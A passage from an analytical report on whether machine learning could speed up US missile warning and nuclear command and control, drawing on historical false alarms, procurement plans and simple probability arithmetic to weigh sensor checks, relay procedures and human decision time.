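FORGE has also been slow to develop. Government auditors warned in 2023 that key pieces might not be ready until after 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025). In May 2025, officials expected its command-and-control part to work fully in 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025). It can therefore take years before a ground system is able to run a better algorithm.

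### Combining the sensors

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, is seeking software that would combine satellite images, live video, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. Responses to its request for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, are due by 24 September 2026. The unit says existing tools struggle to tell apart objects that are close together and to keep their models of threats current.

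Software that combines data from several sensors has to match the detections that come from the same missile. If a satellite reports three hot spots and a radar later reports four objects, the software must work out which object belongs to which hot spot, and whether the fourth is a missile the satellite missed, a discarded rocket stage or an error. A wrong match can give one missile two tracks or merge two missiles into one track, and the attack assessment then starts from a wrong count.

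The unit wants data to appear on a screen within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. Normal traffic would be 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, around 200 times as much. The unit also wants alerts to include a confidence score and the source of the data, in a form that an analyst or another machine can act on.

Five seconds is very short compared with the three minutes that Blair's crews need. The Defense Innovation Unit does not give the present delay, however, so the time saved could be anything from negligible to substantial. If the software shortens the human part at all, it will be because crews can look at one combined picture instead of comparing several. The unit gives extra credit to bidders who can show significant improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but that criterion is not yet evidence of results.

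### What the software can learn from

Missile warning lacks the plentiful data that the Indian air force has for tracking aircraft. Aircraft fly every day, and an analyst can usually find out afterwards what each track was. *CB+NN Ensemble to Improve Tracking Accuracy in Air Surveillance* describes models trained on about 13 million real data points from radars that track aircraft over India. In tests, accuracy rose from 91 to 96 per cent, cutting errors by more than half.

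There is some real data for missile warning too, because countries test missiles and launch satellites, and armies have fired many shorter-range missiles in recent wars. According to Buckley Space Force Base, Lieutenant General David Miller said in July 2025 that Mission Delta 4's crews had tracked thousands of missile launches in two years. A program can learn from such records to tell a rocket plume from a fire.

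The records contain no example of a large nuclear attack, however, and almost none of a long-range missile fired in war. Data from hundreds of Iranian missiles fired at Israel are of little use for training the software to recognise a Russian salvo, which would involve different missiles, longer burns and perhaps simultaneous attacks on the sensors. Agahi adds that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context, which the software may lack. Data from more launches will make the software better at identifying missiles, but not much better at judging whether a launch is an attack on the country it is meant to warn.

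Engineers can fill some of the gaps with simulated data. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest modelling the combustion of new or rarely tested rockets to predict what their launches would look like. They are more cautious about simulating the failure of a warning system, for which little real data exists. A simulation contains only the faults its designers thought of, so a program can do well on simulated failures and still mishandle a real one. The Defense Innovation Unit counts the ability to generate synthetic data as an advantage in a bid, but it also wants bidders to test their models against representative operational cases.

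Hruby and Miller point out that software with hand-written rules can fail suddenly when no rule covers the case, and that trained software can do so when the case is too unlike its training examples. Trained software usually copes with more conditions if its data are good. Hruby and Miller also cite Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, who expect nuclear systems to keep using rule-based software because the consequences of failure are so serious.

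New missiles are a particular problem for a false-track filter. Stengel said that developers have to add each new foreign weapon to the training scenarios. Until they do, its track may resemble the false tracks more than those of known missiles, and the filter might discard it. Northrop intends to show doubtful tracks to an operator, which is a sensible protection but may make the saving in time smaller than the 80 per cent suggests.

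An adversary could make the problem worse. Hruby and Miller describe two general methods: corrupting the examples the software learns from, and giving it inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. Corrupted examples are often hard to notice until the software has made a mistake. Hruby and Miller want developers to test for both kinds of attack before putting such software into a nuclear system and to keep checking afterwards, though in 2021 they thought the methods were still at a very early stage.

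Confidence scores cannot fully solve these problems. A score of 90 per cent is calibrated if nine out of ten alerts with that score turn out to be missiles. Developers can check this for common events by counting. For a score of 99.9 per cent, they would need about 1,000 alerts with that score to expect even one error, and several thousand to measure the error rate properly. Those alerts would also have to resemble the situation in which a president might rely on the score, and no such collection exists for a nuclear attack. Developers must then extrapolate from tests, space launches and smaller wars, and the figure on the screen does not show that they have done so.

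A crew may also not be able to find out why the score is high. Hruby and Miller note that it may be impossible to establish why a neural network, the most common kind of machine learning, produced a particular output. This is a serious disadvantage for a crew chief who has to vouch for a report within three minutes, but less so if the software also presents evidence that a person can check. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes tools for analysts of infrared satellite data. They include a classifier and a false-data filter, but also a tool for comparing a new track with historical ones. The designers think that algorithms are best at processing large amounts of data and that trained people are best at recognising unusual cases.

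### When there are too many launches

Another argument for machine learning is the number of launches to process, and it would hold even if the software saved only a few seconds on each. Missile launches used to come one at a time. On 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel, a volume that was unprecedented for Mission Delta 4. A Space Force officer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that hearing the alert tone 300 times would "give you nightmares for the rest of your life".

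Small time savings add up when a crew handles launches one at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew spends 15 seconds on each track. Handling 200 missiles would take 50 minutes, much longer than a medium-range missile's flight. If software cut the time to 10 seconds per track, the last report would come almost 17 minutes earlier. Real crews divide the work and report launches in groups, so they are surely much faster, but small savings would still add up.

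The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 have made this argument more persuasive. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the Defense Innovation Unit's project to the wars in Ukraine and Iran and to overworked operators, who must decide quickly where to use a limited stock of interceptors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* (2025) points out that China or Russia could fire far larger volleys than Iran. New satellites also add to operators' workload because they produce more data and more false tracks, even when missile launches do not increase.

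The increase in workload is hard to measure from public data. McCorvey's figures of 6,500 potential events a month and 1,200 false alarms for each real event would mean only five or six real events a month, whereas Miller's "thousands" of launches in two years come to at least 80 a month. Launches may have become much more frequent after McCorvey's team made its estimate, but the two figures probably also count different things. For example, one may count separate launches and the other whole events. This uncertainty affects any argument for automation that relies on the ratio of 1,200 to one.

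The second Iranian attack of 2024 is the main evidence that machine learning may not be strictly necessary for processing warnings faster. On 1 October Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, and the warning crews did better than in April. Ayre (2026), in *Seconds Matter*, reports that the team led by Captain Olivia Lane cut its processing time by more than 38 per cent. He credits lessons from the first attack and does not mention AI. The same percentage reduction would take a little over a minute off Blair's three minutes, but a crew that expects an Iranian barrage is not in the same position as one that sees an unexpected launch from Russia.

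Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* explains some of what changed. The squadrons trained on simulations based on the April attack. Staff at the operations centre had no time to read out the usual script for each missile, so they shortened the reports to the critical information. They also removed some data bottlenecks, and Space Systems Command rushed out updates to how the software displayed data. Ordinary software therefore helped, along with changes to what people had to read and say.

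The argument from volume still holds, because training and shorter reports can help a crew only up to a point. A crew that can manage 200 missiles may still fail with 1,000, and FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) says Iran coordinated its launches in October so that Israel could not reload its interceptors between them. The case for machine help is strongest in missile defence, where each missile can kill as many people as the one before and somebody has to deal with all of them.

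A president deciding whether to order nuclear retaliation needs to know that an attack is under way, roughly how large it is and where it is going, and the first few dozen tracks may be enough for that. Sorting the remaining tracks faster would improve the estimate of the attack's size and could help a crew notice a nuclear missile among conventional ones. But it would save no time when the screen shows a single unexplained track, because the crew spends its three minutes deciding whether to believe it.

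## Checking whether a warning is real

Crews and commanders deliberately take time to question a warning, because acting on a false one could start a nuclear war. The American system requires them to wait for more evidence and compare what they have, although NORAD's commander could make an attack assessment almost at once by accepting whatever the satellites reported. Software that shortens this stage is useful only if it does the checking sooner or better, because people could already save time by skipping the checks.

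### How many false reports to accept

The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed divides warning into three tasks. Detection picks out a launch from a background that includes aurora and solar glare, discrimination separates threatening launches from harmless ones, and notification carries the results to the command centres. The military can reduce false reports in each task, usually by accepting more missed launches, but can never eliminate them.

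The instruction balances speed against certainty differently for regional wars and for nuclear attack. A short-range missile fired at troops abroad lands within minutes, so regional commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning. Reports go out as fast as possible, and the commanders accept that more of them will be false. A false report may send soldiers to a shelter for nothing, which does little harm. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires information to be "unambiguous" as well as timely. Hayes thinks this requirement is often misleading, because real-world information is usually degraded.

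An operator in the regional system normally has to take two separate actions to send a report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. That can hardly save more than a few seconds, and it removes a safeguard when a mistaken report could do the most harm. The regional and nuclear warning systems also share satellites and a ground station, so a fault in this equipment could affect both.

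### What the second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a warning with two different kinds of sensor, probably takes more minutes than any other check. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes it as a fundamental feature of the American system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a radar in Greenland reported a missile attack in October 1960 after picking up echoes from the moon. An infrared satellite would not have confirmed that report, because the moon has no rocket plume. Radar can similarly check an infrared satellite's warning, which may be caused by sunlight on a cloud.

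Checking a warning against radar means waiting for the missile to come within the radar's view, which happens between minutes 10 and 15 in Blair's timeline. There may also be no second sensor covering the missile's path. Under the 2011 instruction, a type of sensor gets the top rating, green, if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come, so up to a quarter of that area could lack coverage while the status board is green.

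The command posts confer while they wait. As Hart and Goldwater describe it, a missile display conference brings in the duty officers, and NORAD's commander decides whether the data indicate a threat. If the data might indicate one, a threat assessment conference adds more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would add the president.

| Conferences, from Hart and Goldwater | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
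|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The duty officers and NORAD's commander thus settled nearly every warning at the lowest level. In eighteen months there were 147 possible threats, about two a week, but only four threat assessment conferences. Barbara Marsh's 1985 thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, continued the count into the 1980s. In Hayes's summary of her figures, routine conferences more than doubled from their level in the late 1970s and conferences about possible threats quadrupled, but only six events led to a threat assessment conference. Hayes knows of no comparable public figures for recent years.

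Two of the four conferences in the table did not involve computer faults. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified a rocket body about to fall out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* probably concerns the same alarm. William Odom, the White House aide who doubted that warning systems were good enough, told his superior Zbigniew Brzezinski that the alarm had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

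The missiles in the other case were real. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during troop training. The "fan" of one missile, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once the staff knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Confirming the launch with a second sensor could not have settled the matter, because the staff needed to know where the missiles were going.

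### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had the unmistakable signatures of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards an explanation that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Within sixty seconds, staff at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and silo missiles, noticed evidence inconsistent with a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. The staff formally judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first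 alarm.

Other accounts differ on several points:

- The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment. The two counts may start or stop at different events.
- The National Security Archive also has eight minutes, and 1,400 missiles on the screens. Brown's 200 were only the submarine missiles.
- The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. He was defending the system, but he was also reporting to the president in secret with the records available to him.
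- Wright blames a technician who loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because test software was already running on NORAD's computer when its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

GAO (1985), Congress's auditor, blamed lax test procedures. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

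Faster processing would only have put the false attack on the screens sooner. Software trained to recognise an attack by its pattern might well have made things worse by confirming the alarm, since the scenario imitated that pattern. A much simpler program that compared the display with the reports coming directly from the sensors could have shown within seconds that no sensor had reported the missiles. People noticed the mismatch in about a minute and took up to five more to reach a formal judgement, so such a program might have saved several minutes.

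### June 1980

Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Seven months later, a different fault produced three more false alarms. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) describes the first, on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody took any action.

The second alarm started at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for twelve minutes before it also began to show missiles. It then showed another 220 ICBMs, listed as having already landed.

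The fault was in equipment that put NORAD's data into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. A faulty chip worth 46 cents replaced some of the zeros with twos, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack.

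Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the course of a plausible attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. It still took 32 minutes to end the threat assessment conference, which the Pentagon duty officer had convened partly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. "Minutes to resolution" can therefore mean a few minutes or half an hour here, depending on whether resolution is when people stop believing the alarm or when the procedure ends.

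Engineers then installed a program to catch any repeat of the error. On 6 June the error came back, the program failed to identify it at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again. But NORAD's staff immediately said they had no confidence in the displays, SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes, and, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference. One likely reason is that the command posts had set up a continuous telephone conference after the alarm of 3 June.

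Some details are still disputed. Hart and Goldwater write that the error recurred on 6 June because NORAD was deliberately running the same configuration to find the cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again. Both statements would be true if only the later tests failed to reproduce the fault.

In a famous telephone call, Odom woke Brzezinski to report an attack. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Gates dates the call to November 1979, and the National Security Archive followed him in 2012. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980, which fits the time of the June alarm much better.

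Faster processing would have made no difference in June 1980, because the processing was correct and the error came afterwards. Better checks on the messages would have helped, and NORAD soon added them. New programs traced each message to make sure the output matched the input. A new screen let NORAD's staff see what the other posts were receiving, and the line test no longer looked like an attack warning. None of these changes required machine learning. SAC also slowed its own reaction. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack, but now, under most conditions, first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct reports from the sensors.

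That comparison was possible because the satellites and the coastal radars sent their data straight to every command post as well as through NORAD. The Defense Innovation Unit wants a single merged picture. If that picture replaced the separate feeds, a crew could not notice a fault in the merging.

### September 1983 and January 1995

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no confirmation from radar, which could not have detected missiles from the United States until some time later. According to Sankaran, the system gave the warning its highest certainty rating, but Petrov reported it as false. He had a gut feeling, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. By most accounts, he decided within about five minutes. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellite detected sunlight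 reflecting off high clouds.

A faster computer could have made this worse, because it would have given the wrong answer sooner and with the same confidence. Software better at recognising reflections might have prevented the alarm. Of the four cases, this is the most promising for machine learning, because satellites record many reflections that engineers can collect as training examples. Ordinary software could also have predicted when the sun, clouds and satellite would line up, if someone had programmed it to do so.

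In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights, and a Russian radar crew thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the crew. The warning went as far as President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. By most accounts, the Russians took roughly eight minutes to establish that the rocket was not heading for their territory, though specialists disagree about how close Russia came to deciding to launch its own missiles.

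An infrared satellite would also have detected the Norwegian rocket, so dual phenomenology (checking a warning with two different kinds of sensor) would not have exposed the mistake. The rocket's path exposed it, as with the Soviet missiles of March 1980. Faster tracking might have slightly reduced the time taken to recognize the mistake. A program that compared each new track with a list of announced launches could have saved nearly all of that time, but only if somebody had entered Norway's notice in the list.

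### Why most alarms are false

Each of these alarms turned out to be false, and arithmetic suggests that most future ones will be too, even if the detectors are extremely accurate. The reason is that real attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the accuracy of a detector with the rarity of what it is looking for:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (h × r) ÷ (h × r + f × (1 − r))

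Here r is the share of suspicious events that are real attacks, h is the share of real attacks that set off the alarm, and f is the share of harmless events that set it off.

Hart and Goldwater reported 147 possible threats in eighteen months, or about 100 a year. If a real attack happens once in 1,000 years, one suspicious event in 100,000 is an attack, and r is 0.00001. Suppose also that a sensor correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of attacks and 99.9 per cent of harmless events, which makes h 0.999 and f 0.001. Out of 100,000 events, it will raise the alarm for the one real attack and for about 100 harmless events. An alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

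Suppose a second sensor with the same accuracy checks every alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. It will wrongly confirm only one in 1,000 of the 100 false alarms, or 0.1 on average, and will almost certainly confirm the real attack. When both sensors agree, the chance of a real attack rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. However, if an alarm needs both sensors, they will miss about 0.2 per cent of real attacks instead of 0.1 per cent.

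How well a second sensor can check the first depends on whether their errors are independent. The last column of this table assumes that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, such as a fault in a computer they share.

| Assumed frequency of real attacks (illustrative) | Chance of an attack if one sensor reports it | If two independent sensors agree | If they share one error in ten |
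|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 suspicious events, as in a severe crisis | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| Once in 100 years | 9% | 99% | 50% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| Once in 10,000 years | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |

If two sensors share one error in ten, most of the benefit of the second sensor is lost. The computer faults of 1979 and 1980 were so worrying because a computer that handles data from both sensors can make them appear to agree when neither has detected a missile.

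Machine learning can improve warnings from the satellite, but that helps much less than waiting a few minutes for an independent check by radar. Suppose a program removed 80 per cent of the false alarms, the proportion of false tracks that McCorvey's team reported removing. In the 1,000-year case, the chance that an alarm is real would rise from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Even a 90 per cent reduction would raise it only to 9 per cent, whereas adding radar would raise it to 91 per cent.

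The calculation is weak because nobody knows r, how often real attacks will happen. In a crisis, people will also raise their estimate of r, often with good reason, and an alarm they would have dismissed a week earlier may then seem as likely to be true as false. Scott Sagan, a political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if political tension had been high or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time.

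### A program that argues for a false alarm

Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that no attack is under way. It would be trained on past false alarms and would examine an alert from several points of view, not only the technical one. In 2021, the American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made a similar recommendation, that AI should help "to validate single sensor detections and potentially eliminate false detections" (quoted in Tamburrini, 2023, *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*).

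Sankaran argues from history that individuals with a gut feeling have prevented disaster when the technology was wrong. Petrov's case fits this well, but the American cases of 1979 and 1980 fit it less well because the staff had direct evidence from working sensors. A program that assembled this evidence in the first minute would have been useful in both American cases. It could have reported that the satellites had detected no plumes, that the command posts had received different numbers, or that a test was running on the same computer. The crew could have verified each statement quickly.

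A program that gave only a probability would be harder to use. Tamburrini points out that any statistical classifier makes some mistakes, so people have to check its answers, which may take up the time the classifier was supposed to save. A president who heard that an alarm was "94 per cent likely to be false" would also want to know why, and if the program was a neural network, there may be no way to explain the figure.

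Training is the larger problem. All 3,850 missile display conferences in Hart and Goldwater's figures ended without an attack. A program that always classified warnings as false would have been right every time, but it could never detect an attack. Learning to tell real warnings from false ones would also require examples of attacks, which can only come from simulations. The test data behind the November 1979 false alarm was such a simulation. A program trained on similar scenarios, with no access to the separate sensor reports, would probably have classified that alarm as real.

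A program could also check evidence from outside the warning system, such as whether the other side's leaders had gone into shelters or its submarines had left port. It could do this before any alarm, so the check would take no time during one. But an adversary that fears an attack makes many of the same preparations as one planning to attack. Sankaran describes how parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, chose not to respond in kind. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". A program that counted Soviet preparations would probably have advised against his decision.

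A wrong reassurance could also be costly. If the president waits during a real attack, the United States may lose its silo missiles, although its submarines could still retaliate. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war that nobody had intended. If C is the cost of launching by mistake and W is the cost of waiting during a real attack, launching makes sense only when:

P(attack) > C ÷ (C + W)

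If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the president should be more than 99 per cent sure before launching. Even the 91 per cent from two agreeing sensors is then too low, so the president should wait with or without the program. The harm from waiting, W, is much larger if the first missiles are about to hit Washington, because waiting might leave nobody to order a response.

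The program would also influence the president when it found nothing reassuring. Suppose it correctly identifies 90 per cent of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 1 per cent of real attacks. If the probability of an attack was 91 per cent beforehand, a reassurance would lower it to about 10 per cent, while no reassurance would raise it to 99 per cent. The president would then have a final reason to launch, from a tool designed to encourage restraint. That reason would be mistaken if the program had failed to reassure because of a new kind of fault that was missing from its training data.

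An adversary might also exploit a program that dismissed anything resembling a past false alarm. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, which was sensible for an attack on the silos. It would be dangerous as a fixed rule, because a few submarine missiles might be enough to destroy the command posts in and around Washington. Brown worried that people could make a similar mistake, and in June 1980 he told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real warning "to be ignored".

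Letting a reassurance affect only the decision to launch can limit the damage if the reassurance is wrong. Crews could still start the bombers' engines, and staff could still move the president to safety, since both steps are reversible. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's decision to start its engines on these grounds. But these precautions also carry a risk, because the other side may detect them. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might mistake an American alert for the start of an attack and respond with one of their own. A Pentagon official could only say he hoped that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

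## Passing the warning up and the order down

After NORAD's commander judges a warning, people have to relay it to the president and then relay the president's order to the missiles. The data can cross the country in a fraction of a second, but in Blair's timeline people need eleven minutes for the calls, briefing, codes and keys. The argument that the human chain is the bottleneck is based on this difference.

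### Who blames the human chain

General Terrence O'Shaughnessy came closest to making the argument outright. As head of NORAD, he told a Senate committee in February 2020 that the military had to get away from "human in the loop" or, as he sometimes found, "the human is the loop" (FedScoop's *AI needs humans ‘on the loop’ not ‘in the loop’*). Instead of a person who must approve a machine's action beforehand, he preferred a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine while it acts. He was particularly worried about hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre to avoid older sensors.

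He was, however, discussing attack detection and defence, not launch orders. He also blamed sensors that could not exchange data for delaying the defence. His testimony supports automating detection but does not establish whether people are the slowest part of the nuclear chain.

His successor, General Glen VanHerck, complained that warnings were relayed by telephone. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of a radar that detects a Russian bomber approaching from the north-east. The controllers ring a command center, an operator there rings the NORAD region concerned, and then someone rings VanHerck's headquarters. The calls take minutes. VanHerck wanted everyone to look at one shared display instead.

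A bomber needs hours to reach its target, so a few minutes of telephoning matter much less than in a missile attack. Missile warning also avoids part of this delay, because several command posts receive the satellite data at once. The example is good evidence that successive calls waste time, but it doesn't show how much time a missile warning loses.

Saltini and colleagues write that people cannot route command information at machine speed through a network under attack. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, a general likewise says that a human operator could not work out the safest path for a message if an enemy had compromised some of the signals.

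Sankaran comes close to making the bottleneck argument, and he also gives a reason for the slow relay. Each level hears of the threat as the analysis progresses, so that senior officials aren't flooded with raw reports. He traces this design to a task force that McNamara set up early in the ICBM era. The task force found that the weapons had advanced beyond the means of commanding them, and it recommended a more centralised system with stronger civilian oversight.

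None of these people provides measurements of how time is spent during a missile alert. Blair's estimates are still the best numerical evidence for the bottleneck argument, but they do not separate time spent passing a warning on from time spent thinking about it.

The remedy also depends on the kind of bottleneck. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* distinguishes the process of making nuclear decisions from the systems that support it. A new rule will not fix a bad telephone line, nor will a better line help an officer who may not call the White House until the secretary of defense agrees.

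### How a spoken warning works

The most detailed public description of the calls is in the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed, although parts of the released copy are blacked out. Its detailed voice procedures are for regional warning. Hayes mentions national conferences for threats to North America but gives no script for them.

A regional report goes through these steps:

1. The site that detects the launch first opens a conference line and announces that a launch report is coming.
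2. It reports whether there are one or several launches, names the nearest country and, where the regional command requires it, lists the areas at risk.
3. It polls the listeners, which means calling on each in turn to acknowledge. If one does not answer, the caller says "Nothing heard" and moves on, and someone normally tries that listener on another line.
4. The Missile Warning Center, which has been listening from the start, checks the report against everything else it has. It then gives a summary with a worst case and any information it knows to be false.
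5. The center polls the main regional command posts once more.

The procedure does not depend on everyone answering. Listeners may leave the call for more urgent work, and the instruction warns callers to expect no answer from some of them, especially in a real event.

The opening report is about 30 words long and takes 12 seconds to read at an ordinary speaking pace. If four command posts each need three seconds to acknowledge, the poll takes another 12 seconds. A summary and a final poll, each also lasting 12 seconds, bring the total to 48 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a delay of several minutes comes mostly from waiting for people or working out what to tell them, rather than from reading the script.

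Computers also send the report as data, so the call partly confirms what is already on the listeners' screens. An operator normally has to take two actions to release this data message. Hayes points out that this is not a two-person rule, because the same operator takes both. The two actions protect against accidental release, but not against an operator who believes a false report.

The instruction also requires a site that releases a false report to immediately send a cancellation message and announce the cancellation on the conference line. If faulty equipment keeps producing errors, the site can switch off its transmissions until someone fixes the fault.

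Some of the work is manual. The instruction refers to "walkers", who Hayes thinks are officers moving between consoles to collect, reconcile and pass on reports. He suggests they notice discrepancies that people at a single screen would miss, and he expects AI to take on more of this role.

The military has probably measured much of the delay that outsiders can only estimate. The instruction lists ten measures of performance for regional warning, all blacked out. Hayes believes they include the time from sensor to report and the time a message takes to reach everyone on the network.

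### Saving time without machine learning

A chain of calls takes as long as all the calls put together, whereas a conference call takes only as long as the slowest person to answer:

- one after another: total time = number of calls × time per call
- all at once: total time = slowest answer

Suppose each of the three calls in the bomber example takes 40 seconds. Made one after another, they take two minutes. A conference call that everyone answers within 40 seconds would save 80 seconds, but it requires a shared line and a rule that lets the radar's controllers use it.

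One person can still delay a conference. If eight people each have a 90 per cent chance of answering within a minute, all eight will do so only 43 per cent of the time, but at least six will do so 96 per cent of the time. A rule that lets the conference start with six would prevent most of the long waits, provided the missing people are not the ones whose judgement matters most. The calculation assumes that people answer independently, which would not hold if an attack or a power failure cut off several at once.

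| Part of the delay | What could shorten it without machine learning | What machine learning might add |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a report | Rehearsal and a shorter script | Sorting the evidence for the crew |
| Convening a conference | Calling everyone at once; deciding beforehand who is essential | Very little |
| Briefing the president | A fixed format that the president has practised | Drafting and updating a summary |
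| Reaching the president | Aides and secure equipment close by at all times | Very little |
| Authenticating and sending the order | Prepared message formats and regular practice | Choosing routes through a damaged network |
| Action by launch crews | Practice | Very little, because the crews are checking that the order is genuine |

Of the steps in passing a warning up, the briefing is the most promising one for machine learning. Ordinary software can already fill a template with the number of missiles, their origin and the time to impact. When reports are in free text or contradict each other, a language model (software that has learned to write from large amounts of text) could draft a summary within seconds and revise it as each new report arrives.

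But somebody would have to check that draft, and a smooth summary could hide the kind of conflicting numbers that helped expose the false alarm of June 1980. A safer design would list disagreements first, even if the president took longer to hear the summary.

VanHerck tested his shared display in the Global Information Dominance Experiments. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the third experiment, in July 2021, used machine learning to share information among all eleven American combatant commands in real time or near real time. But sharing a radar track mainly requires compatible networks, so the minutes saved on telephone calls would not be due to machine learning. Machine learning is better suited to another part of the test, in which a team gathered early signs of trouble from 120 days of geopolitical events.

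VanHerck hoped for a much larger gain from such signs. According to GovCIO Media, he wanted decision-makers to have the information before a bomber took off or a submarine launched a missile, so that they could still deter the attack by making phone calls, issuing public statements or moving troops. This might give them hours or days, but only if the other side's preparations were visible and the software interpreted them correctly, so it would not help against a surprise attack.

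### Getting the order to the missiles

By most accounts, the president proves his or her identity with a code from a card. Launch officers work in pairs, and neither can launch alone. They compare the codes in the order with codes from a locked safe. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, described the purpose of NC3 as knowing when to shoot, that the order is authentic, and when to stop. A quicker procedure would defeat part of that purpose if it made a forged order harder to recognise.

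Machine learning could be more useful for getting the message through. Sending copies by several routes already helps a great deal:

chance that at least one copy arrives = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that one route works, n is the number of routes, and the routes fail independently. With three routes that each work 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is about 97 per cent. The warning system that Hayes describes sends each event report over two routes, a fast one that may not survive an attack and a slower one that should, and the receiving computer throws away the duplicate.

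Sending copies by several routes is less reassuring if an enemy has broken into one of them, because the traffic on it might reveal that an order is on its way. The general in The War Zone has this problem in mind. Ordinary routing software, such as the internet's, chooses paths by fixed rules and depends on accurate reports about the state of each link. A trained program might recognise signs of tampering that nobody had written a rule for. But it would have to learn those signs from exercises and peacetime intrusions, because no network data exists from a nuclear war.

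Better routing would mostly make the order more likely to arrive, rather than speed it up. It could still ease the pressure on the president to decide quickly, if the president trusts the network to survive. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that leaders may escalate early if they fear losing control of their nuclear forces, and suggests that more automated communications could be harder to disrupt.

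American policy limits how far the government can automate this part of the chain. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Pranay Vaddi quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy. The review commits the government to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. This covers both the warning on its way up and the order on its way down. In the same conversation, however, Chris McGuire, who worked on American nuclear policy at the time, says he wants AI throughout NC3 except in the decision to use the weapons.

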